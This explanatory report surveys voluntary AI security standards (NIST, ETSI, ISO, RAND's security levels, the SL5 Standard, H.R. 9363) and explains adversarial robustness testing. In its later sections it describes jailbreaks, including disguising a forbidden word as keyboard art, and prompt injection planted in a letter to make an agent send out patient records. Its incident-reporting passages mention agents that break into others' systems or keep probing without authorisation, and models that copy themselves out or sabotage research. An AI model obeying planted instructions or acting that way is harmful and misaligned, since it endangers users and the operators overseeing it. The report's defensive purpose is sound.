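# Voluntary AI security standards: robustness, interpretability, supply-chain risk and model tampering

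## What is a voluntary AI security standard?

A voluntary AI security standard is a published document that sets requirements, guidelines or test methods for protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems against attack, and that no law requires anyone to follow. Government agencies, international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and industry groups whose members build or buy AI all write these standards. In the United States, the main agency that does so is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Department of Commerce that publishes standards and measurement methods but cannot regulate.

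Much of what a voluntary AI security standard covers, such as passwords, access lists and locked server rooms, would be familiar to anyone who has secured an ordinary computer network. AI adds subjects that older security standards cover only in part. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation to explain or predict its behaviour. Supply-chain risk comes from the data, software and ready-made models that a developer takes from others. Model tampering is unauthorised change to a model's weights, code, instructions or configuration.

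### Models and systems

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behavior depends on numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them or more. During training, a computer runs the model on large amounts of data and adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to a target. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a finished model, usually to give it a new skill or manner. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one.

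Programmers do not write a model's weights, so they cannot read them the way they read code. An altered weight looks like any other number, which makes tampering hard to spot and is why security specialists are interested in interpretability.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft of US legislation on AI security, defines a model as an AI system component that produces outputs or behaviours from a defined set of inputs, and a system as any software, hardware, tool or service that runs wholly or partly on AI. A shop's customer-service chatbot, for example, is a system made up of a model, the shop's standing instructions to it, filters on its inputs and outputs, and perhaps access to customer records. A standard should state whether it covers models or systems, because the other components change the risk. A model that fails against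 one attack in ten when tested alone may do better behind a good filter, but may do far more damage if it is connected to a mailbox.

### Five kinds of document

People call at least five kinds of document "standards", but it is possible to fail to meet only some of them. Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model and worries that somebody altered the file on the way.

A taxonomy sorts things into named classes but requires nothing. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for example, classifies attacks on machine learning, which would give the hospital terms to describe its worry. A framework organises goals and practices but sets few requirements that anyone can pass or fail. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, sorts the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that followed it would put altered files on its list of risks and name someone to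 deal with them, but it could follow the framework faithfully without ever checking its files.

A catalogue of controls is more specific. A control is a safeguard, such as a rule that staff verify the origin of every model before they use it. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of more than 240 control objectives for AI. An auditor can ask for evidence on each item, though the hospital still chooses how to do the checking.

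A technical specification removes most of that choice, because it fixes details exactly enough for products from different makers to work together. For example, the Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing specification sets out how a publisher lists the files that make up an AI model, with a digital fingerprint for each, and then signs the list. If a file changes afterwards, its fingerprint no longer matches the one on the list, and the hospital's software reports an error.

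A test method is a procedure that should give comparable results whoever carries it out. For example, MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a benchmark that gives a model hazardous requests twice, first plainly and then using a known technique for getting around safeguards. It measures how much worse the model does the second time. The method doesn't include a pass mark, so a buyer, standards committee or regulator has to set one.

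Real documents mix these kinds, and the verbs help readers tell them apart. ISO's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a document that contains only "should" has no requirements that anyone could fail to meet.

### "Voluntary", and how an organisation shows conformity

A voluntary AI security standard is one that the law does not require organisations to follow, though they can still be under pressure to do so. A buyer may write the standard into a contract, leaving a supplier little choice if that buyer is its largest customer, or a court may treat the standard as a measure of reasonable care. Some companies also name a standard on their websites but do little of what it requires. Outsiders therefore need some form of conformity assessment, which is any procedure for showing that a product or an organisation meets a standard.

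Self-declaration is the cheapest way to claim conformity with a standard. The developer compares its own practice with the standard and signs a statement that it conforms. How far the statement can be trusted depends largely on the consequences the signer would face if it were false.

An independent outside auditor reads policies, interviews staff and samples records, and may then issue a certificate. Often a separate accreditation body checks the auditors. Audits are suited to checking what an organisation does, such as how it controls access to model weights and whether it records the sources of its training data. They are much less useful for assessing how a model behaves under attack.

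That requires testing the product itself. Either the developer or an outsider can run the tests, so a test is not necessarily independent. A result holds only for the version and conditions tested, and developers change their models often. Even if one attack fails, a better one may succeed. Test results are also subject to statistical error. NIST argues in AI 800-3 that evaluations of language models are more statistically valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing the results.

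### Security and safety

Security specialists commonly aim to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Integrity means that nobody changes information or systems without authorisation. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality, a saboteur who edits them breaches integrity, and an attacker who shuts down the service by flooding it with requests breaches availability.

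The four areas mostly concern integrity. Tampering is a loss of integrity by definition. A supply-chain attack usually starts as one, because the attacker alters a component before the developer receives it, but the altered component can then copy secrets or shut the system down. A failure of adversarial robustness is a less obvious case, since the attacker may only choose an input and leave the model unchanged. Specialists generally still count it as an integrity failure because the output is no longer what the owner intended. It becomes a confidentiality failure when the input makes an agent hand over private data, and an availability failure when it sends the agent into endless work. Interpretability doesn't directly protect integrity, confidentiality or availability, but it may help inspectors find damage to integrity that ordinary tests miss.

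These standards concern security, which deals with harm that somebody intends, rather than safety, which deals with harm that arises without an attacker. If a hospital's model recommends the wrong dose for a child because its training data included few children, that is a safety problem. The same error would be a security problem if it were caused by false records that somebody planted in the data.

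Testers have to distinguish accidental failures from attacks, even if a patient harmed by the system may not care about the difference. A safety test can estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use, and for many purposes one failure in a million is tolerable. But an attacker who finds the input that causes that failure will use it every time. Average failure rates are therefore a poor guide to security, and security testers have to look for the worst case.

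Safety and security overlap in practice. An agent that needs a person's approval before it deletes records is less dangerous both when it misreads an instruction and when it encounters a malicious one on a web page. Jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that a model drops its safeguards, belong to both fields because the user deliberately defeats a safety measure, and the result may harm a stranger rather than the system's owner. Safety researchers usually study models that act against their developers' intentions with no outside attacker, but they borrow many of their defenses (isolation, monitoring, narrow permissions) from security.

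### NIST's centre for AI and its names

The part of NIST that tests advanced AI has had three names. Under the Biden administration it was the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a report at the time by SSTI, a US organisation that follows science and technology policy. Its current name, according to its NIST web page, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

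The newest name comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", and agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence to define the new term, so both terms refer to the same technologies. Agencies have mostly complied, though both terms still appear on their websites. Outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities.

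The centre's name has changed, but its work on standards has stayed much the same. The 2025 description that SSTI reproduced and the current NIST page both describe it as helping industry develop voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate their systems. Some of its guidance on testing is still in draft. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on practices for evaluating "uplift", which is roughly the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

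### H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act

H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would write the centre into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with four co-sponsors on 18 June 2026, sixteen days after the president signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to report the bill favourably to the full House. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* dates the vote to 25 June.

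In August 2026 Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still gave that vote as the latest action and classed the bill as in committee. Unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses. It would also bring yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which shortens to CAISI again. (The drafters of the substitute seem to have had trouble keeping up: their entry for the table of contents still has "Standards" where the new name has "Security".)

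The substitute text that Obernolte offered in committee touches on all four areas, in two places. The first is a list of seven threats, and the centre's director would have to evaluate and improve security measures against each. The text does not define these threats, so the descriptions below follow common usage.

| Threat in the bill | What the attacker does | Property mainly at stake | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
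| Model serialization attack | Hides code in the file that stores a model, so that it runs when someone loads the file | Integrity | Supply-chain risk |
| Model tampering | Changes weights, code, instructions or configuration without permission | Integrity | Model tampering |
| Data leakage | Gets private data out of the system, for instance records from the training data | Confidentiality | Partly adversarial robustness |
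| Adversarial prompt injection | Plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email | Integrity | Adversarial robustness |
| Model extraction | Copies a model by sending it many queries and studying the answers | Confidentiality | Outside the four |
| Model jailbreak | Words a request so that the model drops its safeguards | Integrity | Adversarial robustness |
| Supply chain attack | Corrupts data, software or a model before the developer receives it | Integrity | Supply-chain risk |

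None of the seven is chiefly an attack on availability.

The second passage, a paragraph on standards, would have the director support NIST's laboratories in developing standards, guidelines and best practices, and in encouraging their voluntary adoption. The subjects include testing AI systems, and measuring and improving their security and reliability "in areas such as" robustness, interpretability, data-centre security and hardware security. The paragraph does not name tampering or supply-chain attacks. It could still cover them, because it includes any other matter the director thinks appropriate, but the bill as drafted does not guarantee a standard on either. According to the House Science Committee, members added two amendments by voice vote in committee, one on standards for agents and another on explainability and interpretability research.

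Funding may limit how much of this the centre could do. The bill authorises $20 million a year, while Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the figure in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount.

The director would also have to assess whether companies are adopting the standards and what barriers they face. The assessment would cover only organisations that have shown they can develop or evaluate a "covered" AI system. Officials would have 180 days to define which systems are covered, based on their bearing on national or economic security. The hospital in the earlier example only uses a model, so the assessment would almost certainly not include it.

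The bill gives the director no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority, so a company that ignored the standards would face no penalty under it. Information a company gives the director for these purposes would be exempt from disclosure under freedom-of-information law. The director could not publish it without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the activity it concerns. The substitute lets the director publish evaluations of AI systems, but it has no similar clause for the findings on adoption, and the centre's yearly report to Congress need not include them.

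## Which general AI security standards exist, and what do they require?

Under H.R. 9363, the centre's director would assess whether companies adopt AI security standards. As of late 2026, companies can choose from at least ten documents that cover AI security as a whole. Several are still drafts, and only a few contain requirements that a company could fail to meet.

### NIST's four documents

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published on 26 January 2023, is the oldest of these standards. It lists security as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, along with others such as privacy and fairness, and covers none of them in much detail. Another of the seven is "explainable and interpretable". NIST uses "interpretable" to mean that people can make sense of a system's outputs in context, which is different from studying its internal computation.

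NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, according to the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Those deletions alone would change little for a company that uses the framework to protect its models.

SP 800-218A, which NIST published in final form in July 2024, is narrower and more practical. It extends NIST's existing guidance on secure software development with AI-specific tasks, such as guarding a model's weights and examining training data for signs of poisoning (data an attacker has planted to change what the model learns). It offers recommendations and considerations rather than requirements, though a buyer could write any of them into a contract.

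NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use for their own systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes plans for five overlays, which are sets of controls from the catalogue tailored to particular situations. They are for organisations that use chatbots and similar assistants, predictive AI (models that classify or forecast), single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. By 20 October 2026 NIST had released a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. The other four matter more for the newest systems. Many auditors already know how to check SP 800-53 controls, so finished overlays would probably be easier to audit than anything else NIST has written on AI.

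The fourth document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), goes through NIST's general list of cybersecurity outcomes and notes what AI changes about each. It covers every outcome from three angles (securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI) and proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each angle. Much of AI security is ordinary security, and the notes for many outcomes say only "Standard cybersecurity practices apply".

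That text is a preliminary draft, and comments on it closed on 30 January 2026. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026. It held three working sessions in April and May, but in November its page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

### From a UK code to a European standard

The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on it that April. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes the specification's 13 principles, which break down into 72 items that a company can track. The principles cover five phases of an AI system's life, from design to retirement.

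In December 2025 ETSI issued an updated version as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it also builds on earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. It applies to systems that use deep neural networks (Security World Market), which include all of today's large language models.

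The British code uses "shall" for many of its provisions, so a company can fail to meet them. Some are still vague. For example, developers must test a model's security before releasing it, but the code doesn't specify which attacks to test or set a pass mark, so two companies could both comply after tests of very different difficulty.

### The ISO documents

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which includes its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Outside auditors certify companies against the standard. Certification shows that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but it does not evaluate any particular model. A certified company could still sell a chatbot that is easy to jailbreak, provided it had assessed that risk and decided how to handle it.

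ISO/IEC 27090 deals more directly with attacks and gives guidance on threats such as data poisoning and model theft. ISO was still circulating it as a draft in 2025. Because it only makes recommendations, organizations cannot be certified against it.

### Learning from incidents

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the proposal as a request for comments, a much earlier stage than a finished standard, although news reports described it as guidelines.

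Members would report cases in which an AI system broke into somebody else's system, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authorisation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) says they would file a confidential report within four business days, a preliminary public report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. An outsider could check whether a member met those deadlines. But SAFE would not legally protect a company whose report later embarrassed it, and some companies may decide they are better off not reporting. A vice president at Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback".

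SAFE might eventually produce something closer to a technical standard. The Linux Foundation mentions reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations, which the group would base on failures its members report.

The US government followed in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, shutting agents down, and checking containment before restarting them.

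The three agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without anyone's instruction and that compromises its operator's controls. This excludes actions an attacker told the agent to take, so control incidents are a matter of safety rather than security. The SAFE draft doesn't make this distinction: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

The table sets the documents side by side. The entries on coverage are judgements about the main emphasis of each one.

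| Document | Publisher | Date and status | Kind | Areas covered | Can a company fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | January 2023; under revision | Framework | Robustness and supply chain, as broad goals | No |
| SP 800-218A | NIST | July 2024; final | Recommended practices | Supply chain, tampering, some robustness | Not as written, though some items are checkable |
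| Control overlays | NIST | Concept paper August 2025; one outline January 2026 | Catalogue of controls | Supply chain, tampering and robustness, as planned | Probably, once finished |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | Preliminary draft December 2025 | Framework | Supply chain, tampering, some robustness | No |
| Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | UK government | January 2025; final | Principles with provisions | Robustness, supply chain, tampering | Yes, on many provisions |
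| EN 304 223 | ETSI | December 2025; final | Baseline requirements | Robustness, supply chain, tampering | Yes, on many provisions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | December 2023; final | Management-system standard | Supply chain, in part | Yes, as an organisation |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Draft in 2025 | Guidance | Robustness, supply chain, tampering | No |
| SAFE | Open Secure AI Alliance | August 2026; draft for comment | Incident-sharing scheme | Incidents of any kind | Yes, on deadlines, if adopted |
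| Key Practices | NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026; version 1.0 | Recommended practices | Mostly outside the four | No |

The table omits interpretability research because none of the ten gives it more than a passing role. Megas and colleagues come fairly close by advising organisations to learn how a model makes decisions and when it is likely to make mistakes.

### One requirement in three wordings

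Suppose the hospital from the earlier example wants to be sure that the open-weight model it downloaded came from the publisher. Megas and colleagues write in the Cyber AI Profile that organisations "need to understand the origins of AI components". An auditor could ask the hospital about this, but it is hard to think of an answer that would fail, since even "We got it from a well-known website" shows some understanding of where the model came from.

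NIST's SP 800-218A is more definite. It recommends that developers verify the provenance and integrity of an outside model before using it, so an auditor can check whether they did this and whether they did it in time. It doesn't specify a method, so an employee who only glanced at the publisher's name on the download page might sincerely report that the check was done.

The British code instead puts a duty on the publisher. Developers "shall" release cryptographic hashes, the digital fingerprints used in model signing, for the model components they supply to others. Anyone can check whether a publisher has released its hashes, and the hospital's computer can compare them with the downloaded files in minutes.

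The exact wording covers much less, however. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the publisher computed the hash, but not whether somebody poisoned the training data earlier. An attacker who controls the publisher's website can replace both the file and the hash, which is why some publishers also sign their models. The vague sentence in the Cyber AI Profile covers training data, software libraries and hardware, for which no quick test exists.

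### RAND's five security levels

A requirement to protect model weights "adequately" means little until someone decides which attackers to plan for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the US research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each could probably stop.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
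|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Capable professional looking for easy targets | One | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group, or an insider | About 10 experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | About 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | About 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

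Attackers at SL4 and SL5 have different kinds of advantages from those at SL3, as well as more resources. An agency at SL4 can intercept communications networks, and its staff need not fear arrest at home. Attackers at SL5 have expertise years ahead of anything public and can use access their government spent decades building. A company may therefore be unable to reach SL5 just by buying more of the defenses that got it to SL3.

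RAND designed the levels to prevent theft of model weights, so they mainly concern confidentiality. They are also relevant to tampering, because an intruder who cannot access the weights cannot change them. A buyer can learn almost nothing from them about jailbreaks, since a user can jailbreak a chatbot without access to its weights.

### What the SL5 Standard requires

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to turn the top level, SL5, into requirements. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical groups include about 100 people from AI companies, government and the data-centre business. Version 0.1 is dated March 2026 and came out in May. It is an overlay on SP 800-53 that sets out what SL5 would add to existing high-security controls.

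The task force wants AI companies to have the option of working this way by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect them to work this way today. It mainly has in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models would then be worth more inside the company than as a product. The first version concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff.

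Under the draft, the network on which a company develops its models would have no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, where computers run only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave. For example, if a model's weights filled one terabyte and the outgoing link carried one megabit per second (both figures are illustrative), a thief who controlled every computer inside would still need about three months of uninterrupted copying to get the weights out.

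The buildings would follow part of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold classified information, with shielding against stray radio signals and entrances that stop one person from following another in. Staff would fall into five vetting tiers. Only the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they would have to go in pairs. Traffic between a company's sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose it.

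AI chips would also have to encrypt the data that passes between them and be able to lock out their host computer. Data from outside would stay in isolation until it had gone through automated screening and human review. Interpretability research would have to take place inside the enclaves, because it needs direct access to the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious material in training data, and they write that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. The draft therefore requires isolation, screening and investment in research, but a company could comply in full and still train its model on poisoned data.

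Current chips also don't provide enough protection. Nvidia's Blackwell generation relies partly on the host computer's processor to isolate memory, and commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Designing new protections into a chip takes years, so AI companies would have to start negotiating with chip makers well before they needed the protections.

The drafters also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether any encrypted long-distance link can withstand a state attacker. The answers might change the design. If no link is secure enough, large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives, and training one model across several sites might become impractical. This version also has no measures specifically for a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research, though many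 of the defences against spies would help there.

### How experts ranked standards

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compared standards with other ways of improving AI security. They drew up a list of 60 possible projects with the help of five interviews. At a workshop, fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas and scored the projects for importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the substantial efforts already under way.

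The researchers converted the five importance scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and took the average. They calculated cost-effectiveness as follows:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last part of the formula splits the credit equally between a new project and existing ones, so a crowded subject scores low even if it is important.

Standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness in the published list, with a score of 0.54. They ranked eighth by raw score, but the researchers left auditing protocols off the cost-effectiveness list after including them in the list of most important projects. An online hub for security resources ranked first with 2.29, although its importance score was only 8.75, compared with 32.50 for standards. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is about 60 for standards and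 less than 4 for the hub. The hub ranked first because it is easy to set up and few people are working on one.

The exact rank deserves little weight. If all fourteen participants scored standards, one person giving a 4 instead of a 5 would have lowered the average importance by more than six points and the cost-effectiveness score to about 0.43, which is eleventh place or lower. Auditing protocols had a clearer lead over standards, with similar importance (36.83) and more than three times the cost-effectiveness (1.74). On these figures, working out how to check AI companies would be a better next investment than writing more standards for them.

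Some of the authors have a commercial interest in that conclusion, which they disclose. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded it and own shares. Everett Smith co-founded a start-up that makes monitoring tools for agents.

The experts, not the authors, scored importance and effort, but Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop. The two projects closest to Irregular's business, auditing protocols and specifications for red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses), came second and third by raw score. RAND had people without a financial stake review the paper. They saw the disclosures and looked for signs that the method favoured the companies.

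The group of people involved is also small. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the five levels, is a senior author of the study. Thiergart and colleagues thank three of the study's other authors for contributing to the SL5 Standard.

Gekker and colleagues also propose five criteria for a good standard. Organisations of different sizes should be able to adopt it, with clear guidance on which requirements apply to whom. Its requirements should be measurable. For model weights, Gekker and colleagues prefer named controls, such as encryption and network separation, to an instruction to "adequately protect" them. The standard should cover the whole system, including hardware and suppliers, because attackers go around a strong defence. It should reflect real attacks, many of which only governments and large companies see. Its publishers should revise it often enough to keep up with AI.

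The existing documents tend to meet some of these criteria at the expense of others. Almost any organisation can adopt the AI Risk Management Framework, partly because so little in it can be measured. The SL5 Standard has a precise threat model and many measurable controls, but perhaps only a handful of companies could afford to follow it. Frequent revision may be the hardest criterion for public bodies to meet. More than nine months after comments on the Cyber AI Profile closed, NIST was still reviewing them, and AI companies had released several generations of models in the meantime.

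## What does adversarial robustness mean, and how can it be tested?

The British code of practice tells developers to test a model's security before release, but it doesn't specify which attacks to use or what result counts as a pass. Choosing these is harder for some models than for others. For a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, mathematicians can define robustness exactly and sometimes prove it. Nobody has an equivalent definition for a language model, so testers attack the model and count how often the attacks succeed.

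### Robustness of a classifier

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to decide whether an X-ray shows a fracture. An attacker might be able to change the classifier's answer by altering the X-ray so slightly that people see no difference. Researchers had found by 2013 that this was possible with image classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls this kind of attack evasion and the altered input an adversarial example.

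A classifier f is robust at an input x, within a bound ε (epsilon), if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In words, the output stays the same for every change no larger than ε. Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, which can be measured in several ways. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any one number. The ℓ2 measure is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Readers can't interpret a claim that a classifier is "robust to 0.5" unless they know which measure the tester used.

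No useful classifier is robust at every input. Its answer has to switch somewhere between an image it labels "fracture" and one it labels "healthy", and it is not robust at images close to that point. Testers therefore report the share of a test set on which the classifier is both correct and robust.

Testers can use attacks to find an upper bound on the share of images where a classifier is robust, and mathematical certificates to find a lower bound. An attack that flips the answer with a change within ε shows that the classifier is not robust at that image, but a failed attack proves little, because a better one might have worked. A certificate proves that no such change exists, but the method may fail to find a proof even where the classifier is robust. If a classifier gets 1,000 images right, an attack flips 300 of them, and certificates cover 450, the classifier is robust on between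 45% and 70% of those 1,000 images.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing is a way to get certificates for large image classifiers. The tester makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them, and takes the most common answer. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, rather than to the original classifier.

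The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 1.28 and 0.1 becomes about −1.28. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

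R = 0.25 × (1.2816 + 1.2816) ≈ 0.64

The formula works because when an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but most of the new cloud still overlaps the old one. This limits how many votes the most common class can lose. In the worst case, its probability falls from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), while the runner-up's rises from 0.1 to Φ(−1.28 + r/σ). At r = 0.64, both probabilities are one half. For any smaller r, the original answer stays ahead, whichever direction the attacker chooses. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works internally, so it holds for any network.

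In practice nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so testers estimate a cautious lower bound from a sample. Even if the network assigns all 1,000 noisy copies to the same class, testers can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.993, which caps the certified radius at about 1.23 for σ = 0.5. More noise raises that cap but lowers accuracy because the images become harder to classify.

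### What a certificate leaves out

A radius of 0.64 is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker spread an ℓ2 change of 0.64 evenly over the image, each number would change by less than 0.002, which is under half the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. A sticker that covered 20 by 20 pixels and shifted every colour value there by 0.5 would make an ℓ2 change of about 17, far more than the certificate covers.

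Real attackers have no reason to stay within ε. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. They also cite a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks, such as cropping, masking or blurring an image, rather than calculating the smallest change that would work.

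The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will not change. If the classifier misses a fracture, the certificate for that wrong answer can still be valid. A certificate does not show whether someone poisoned the training data either.

Another method is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. This makes a model harder to fool but doesn't prove that it is robust, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Formal verification provides a proof by analyzing the network's arithmetic, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it scales poorly and handles only some kinds of operation.

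### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards for assessing the robustness of neural networks are the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys the available methods and groups them as statistical, formal or empirical. Part 2, a full standard from 2023, sets out how to use formal methods. It covers properties such as stability, meaning that the output stays the same throughout a region of inputs, and sensitivity, meaning how much the output varies within a region. In 2025 ISO was also working on a third part, about statistical methods.

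Part 2 comes closer than anything else in the standards to the definition with ε, and it suits a small network with a narrow job, such as reading a sensor. It is a methodology, so whoever applies it has to choose the region and the bound. If a supplier reports only that it followed ISO/IEC 24029-2, the buyer still needs to know ε, how the supplier measured it, and the share of inputs for which the proof succeeded. For a language model with billions of weights, formal verification requires too much computation, and the definition also has a more basic problem.

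### Why language models need a different measure

The definition for classifiers assumes that a small change to the input should not change the output, but in language a small change can reverse the meaning. "Give the patient penicillin" and "Do not give the patient penicillin" differ by two words, and a good model should treat them differently. Two sentences with no words in common can also mean the same thing. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that replaces a forbidden word with a picture of it made from keyboard characters. Some chatbots that refused the plain request answered the disguised one, although the two had the same meaning.

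A language model's output is also harder to assess than a classifier's. A classifier gives one label, and a tester can see at once whether it has changed. A language model can word a harmless or harmful answer in thousands of ways, so testers need a rule or a judge to decide which answers count as failures. The judge is often another model, which also makes mistakes.

Finally, an attacker who can type anything doesn't need to start from an innocent request and change it slightly. Testers could pick a measure of distance between texts and set an ε for it, but they would learn little about the attacks people actually attempt.

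Robustness tests measure attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate depends on both the system and the attacker. To interpret it, a reader has to know what the attacker knew and could do, how many attempts the attacker had, and what harm counted as success. A 2% success rate for an amateur seeking a rude joke is a very different result from the same rate for an expert seeking a patient's records.

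### NIST's terms for the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues define the main attacks by what the attacker does and what access the attacker has. The hospital examples in the table are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning in the taxonomy | Usual attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Altering an input so that a model puts it in the wrong class | Whoever supplies the input | A fraudster alters an X-ray so that a classifier reports a fracture |
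| Jailbreak | Prompting a model to get around restrictions on its outputs | The user | A user gets a medical chatbot to give dangerous instructions it would normally refuse |
| Direct prompt injection | Adding instructions that compete with the application designer's own | The user | A patient gets a booking assistant to ignore the hospital's rules |
| Indirect prompt injection | Planting instructions in material that the model will read | A third party | A referral letter contains an instruction to send patient records elsewhere |

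Both kinds of prompt injection exploit the same weakness. An application combines its designer's instructions with text from less trusted people in one input, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are only information. In an indirect injection, the victim is often the user, who may only have asked for a summary of a letter.

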